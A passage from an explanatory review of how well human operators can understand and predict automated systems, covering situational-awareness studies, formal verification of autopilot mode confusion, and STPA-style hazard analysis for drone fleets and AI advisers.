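A successful reconstruction also doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted the event. Lundberg and colleagues describe a boy they call Charles, who attended an online school and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could watch him. The best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a four-point scale, but he got 1.75. Interviewers learned that he had spent that term in the basement, where he often played video games. That explanation is easy to follow, but the algorithm's data stopped when he was nine, years before he moved to the basement.

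Machine failures can also be easier to explain afterward than to predict. Ten routine operations that can finish in any order have 3,628,800 possible orders. If one of those orders causes a failure, investigators can read it from the log and study it alone, but anyone trying to predict the failure would have to find that order among all the others. A program might be able to do that, but the log alone isn't enough to establish that it could.

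### How close published studies come

The navigator experiment covers much of the design above. It tested professionals and varied the display and traffic complexity, but it did not vary capability. The study of swarm icons changed only the display, and the nuclear simulator experiment varied the degree of automation instead of capability.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared three interfaces in a ground scenario and an aerial one, with 18 participants, judging by its statistics. The interface significantly affected scores for understanding (p = .006), but not scores for the demands of the situation (p = .072) or the attention available to meet them (p = .168). Understanding was lower in the aerial scenario, but that scenario was also more demanding, so the study can't show whether the vehicles themselves were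 harder to understand. The three scores match the components of a standard self-rating questionnaire, which is a weak measure of comprehension. The study also reports statistical power calculated afterward from the effects it found, but this mostly restates the p-values and doesn't show that 18 people were enough to detect the effects it didn't find.

Kirchner and colleagues came closer to varying capability, because training made their model more accurate while the checkers' task stayed the same. But training also changed the model's writing style, and the model worked alone, unlike a drone in a network. None of these studies varied all three factors with professional operators. They also didn't compare people with a program that saw the same display, so a low score could mean that the display lacked the necessary information or that the person failed to use it.

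### Finding comprehension failures before deployment

Some failures of comprehension can be found in a design before anyone uses it. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, describe a method that starts with a machine's states, the operator's model of them, her display and her task. It then runs the machine and the model side by side. If the same action, in what looks to her like the same situation, can lead to two different results that matter for the task, she can't reliably predict the result.

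They applied it to an airliner's autopilot, asking whether a pilot could always tell if the aircraft would level off at the altitude she had set. As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot enters a capture mode. Suppose it does so at 26,300 feet during a climb to 27,000, and the pilot sets a new altitude as the aircraft passes 26,500. The aircraft will capture the new altitude if she sets 26,400, but it will keep climbing with no limit if she sets 26,200. The outcome depends on the altitude at which capture began, which no display on board retained. The training manual also wrongly implied that either setting would cancel the capture.

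Degani and colleagues support their analysis with a pilot's report. The crew were climbing to 27,000 feet in capture mode when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, when they were at 28,500 feet. The incident illustrates the mode change but not the ambiguity. Since 24,000 feet was far below any likely start of the capture, the crew could have predicted the unlimited climb from the manual's rule. Much of their error was probably in the third part described above, although a clearer signal would have helped them.

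The method can also find the least an operator needs to know. In one example, a machine has three buttons and four states, one of them dangerous. Two of the three safe states allow the same safe choices, so the operator doesn't need to tell them apart, and a display that separates them from the third is enough. This offers a possible test for an inherent limit. If even the smallest adequate display for a task contains more than an operator can read in the time available, no rearrangement of the screen will let her do the task from her own understanding.

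*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews similar work that uses model checking, in which a program searches every state a system can reach. One search found that pressing a certain key on a medical pump replaced the message that it was delivering a drug, while the drug continued to flow. Other searches reproduced known problems with the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner and the speed protection of an older A320. Rediscovering a known problem is weaker evidence than finding a new one, because the researchers knew where to look.

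Bolton and colleagues also describe the method's limits. Each added component multiplies the number of states, so 20 drones with ten modes each have 10²⁰ possible combinations of modes, though software can often avoid checking each one. Researchers must also write down the operator's mental model, which may be incomplete and change from day to day. Degani and colleagues assume that the machine's response in each state is known and always the same, which rules out many learned planners and most groups of language-model agents.

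Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's hazard analysis method, does not need a full list of states. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out its four stages. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them, map who or what controls each process, work out when each command would be unsafe, and describe how someone might come to give an unsafe command. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that the last stage covers late or missing feedback and an operator's wrong beliefs about the system, and that analysts turn each finding into a requirement engineers can test. For the drone fleet, they might notice that "hold position" is dangerous when another aircraft is approaching, and that a pilot could give the command because the map is 20 seconds old. They might then require the map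 to mark any position more than three seconds old.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, look for failures of comprehension directly. They diagram each point where a person and a machine exchange information and ask what could go wrong there. In their invented example, software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. The controller may not understand the recommendation, may take too long to understand it, or may find that it keeps changing. They then trace the consequences. A controller who repeatedly can't follow the advice might start ignoring it or accept it anyway.

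Both methods can identify such a failure at the design stage, when it is still cheap to fix. But analysts could write "the operator does not understand the recommendation" about almost any AI adviser, and neither method provides a way to estimate how often this would happen or whether a better display would prevent it. Larwood and colleagues offer their example as an illustration and did not test whether their method finds real failures. The blind test of foresight could check this by giving the same set of old design documents to two teams, only one of which uses the method.
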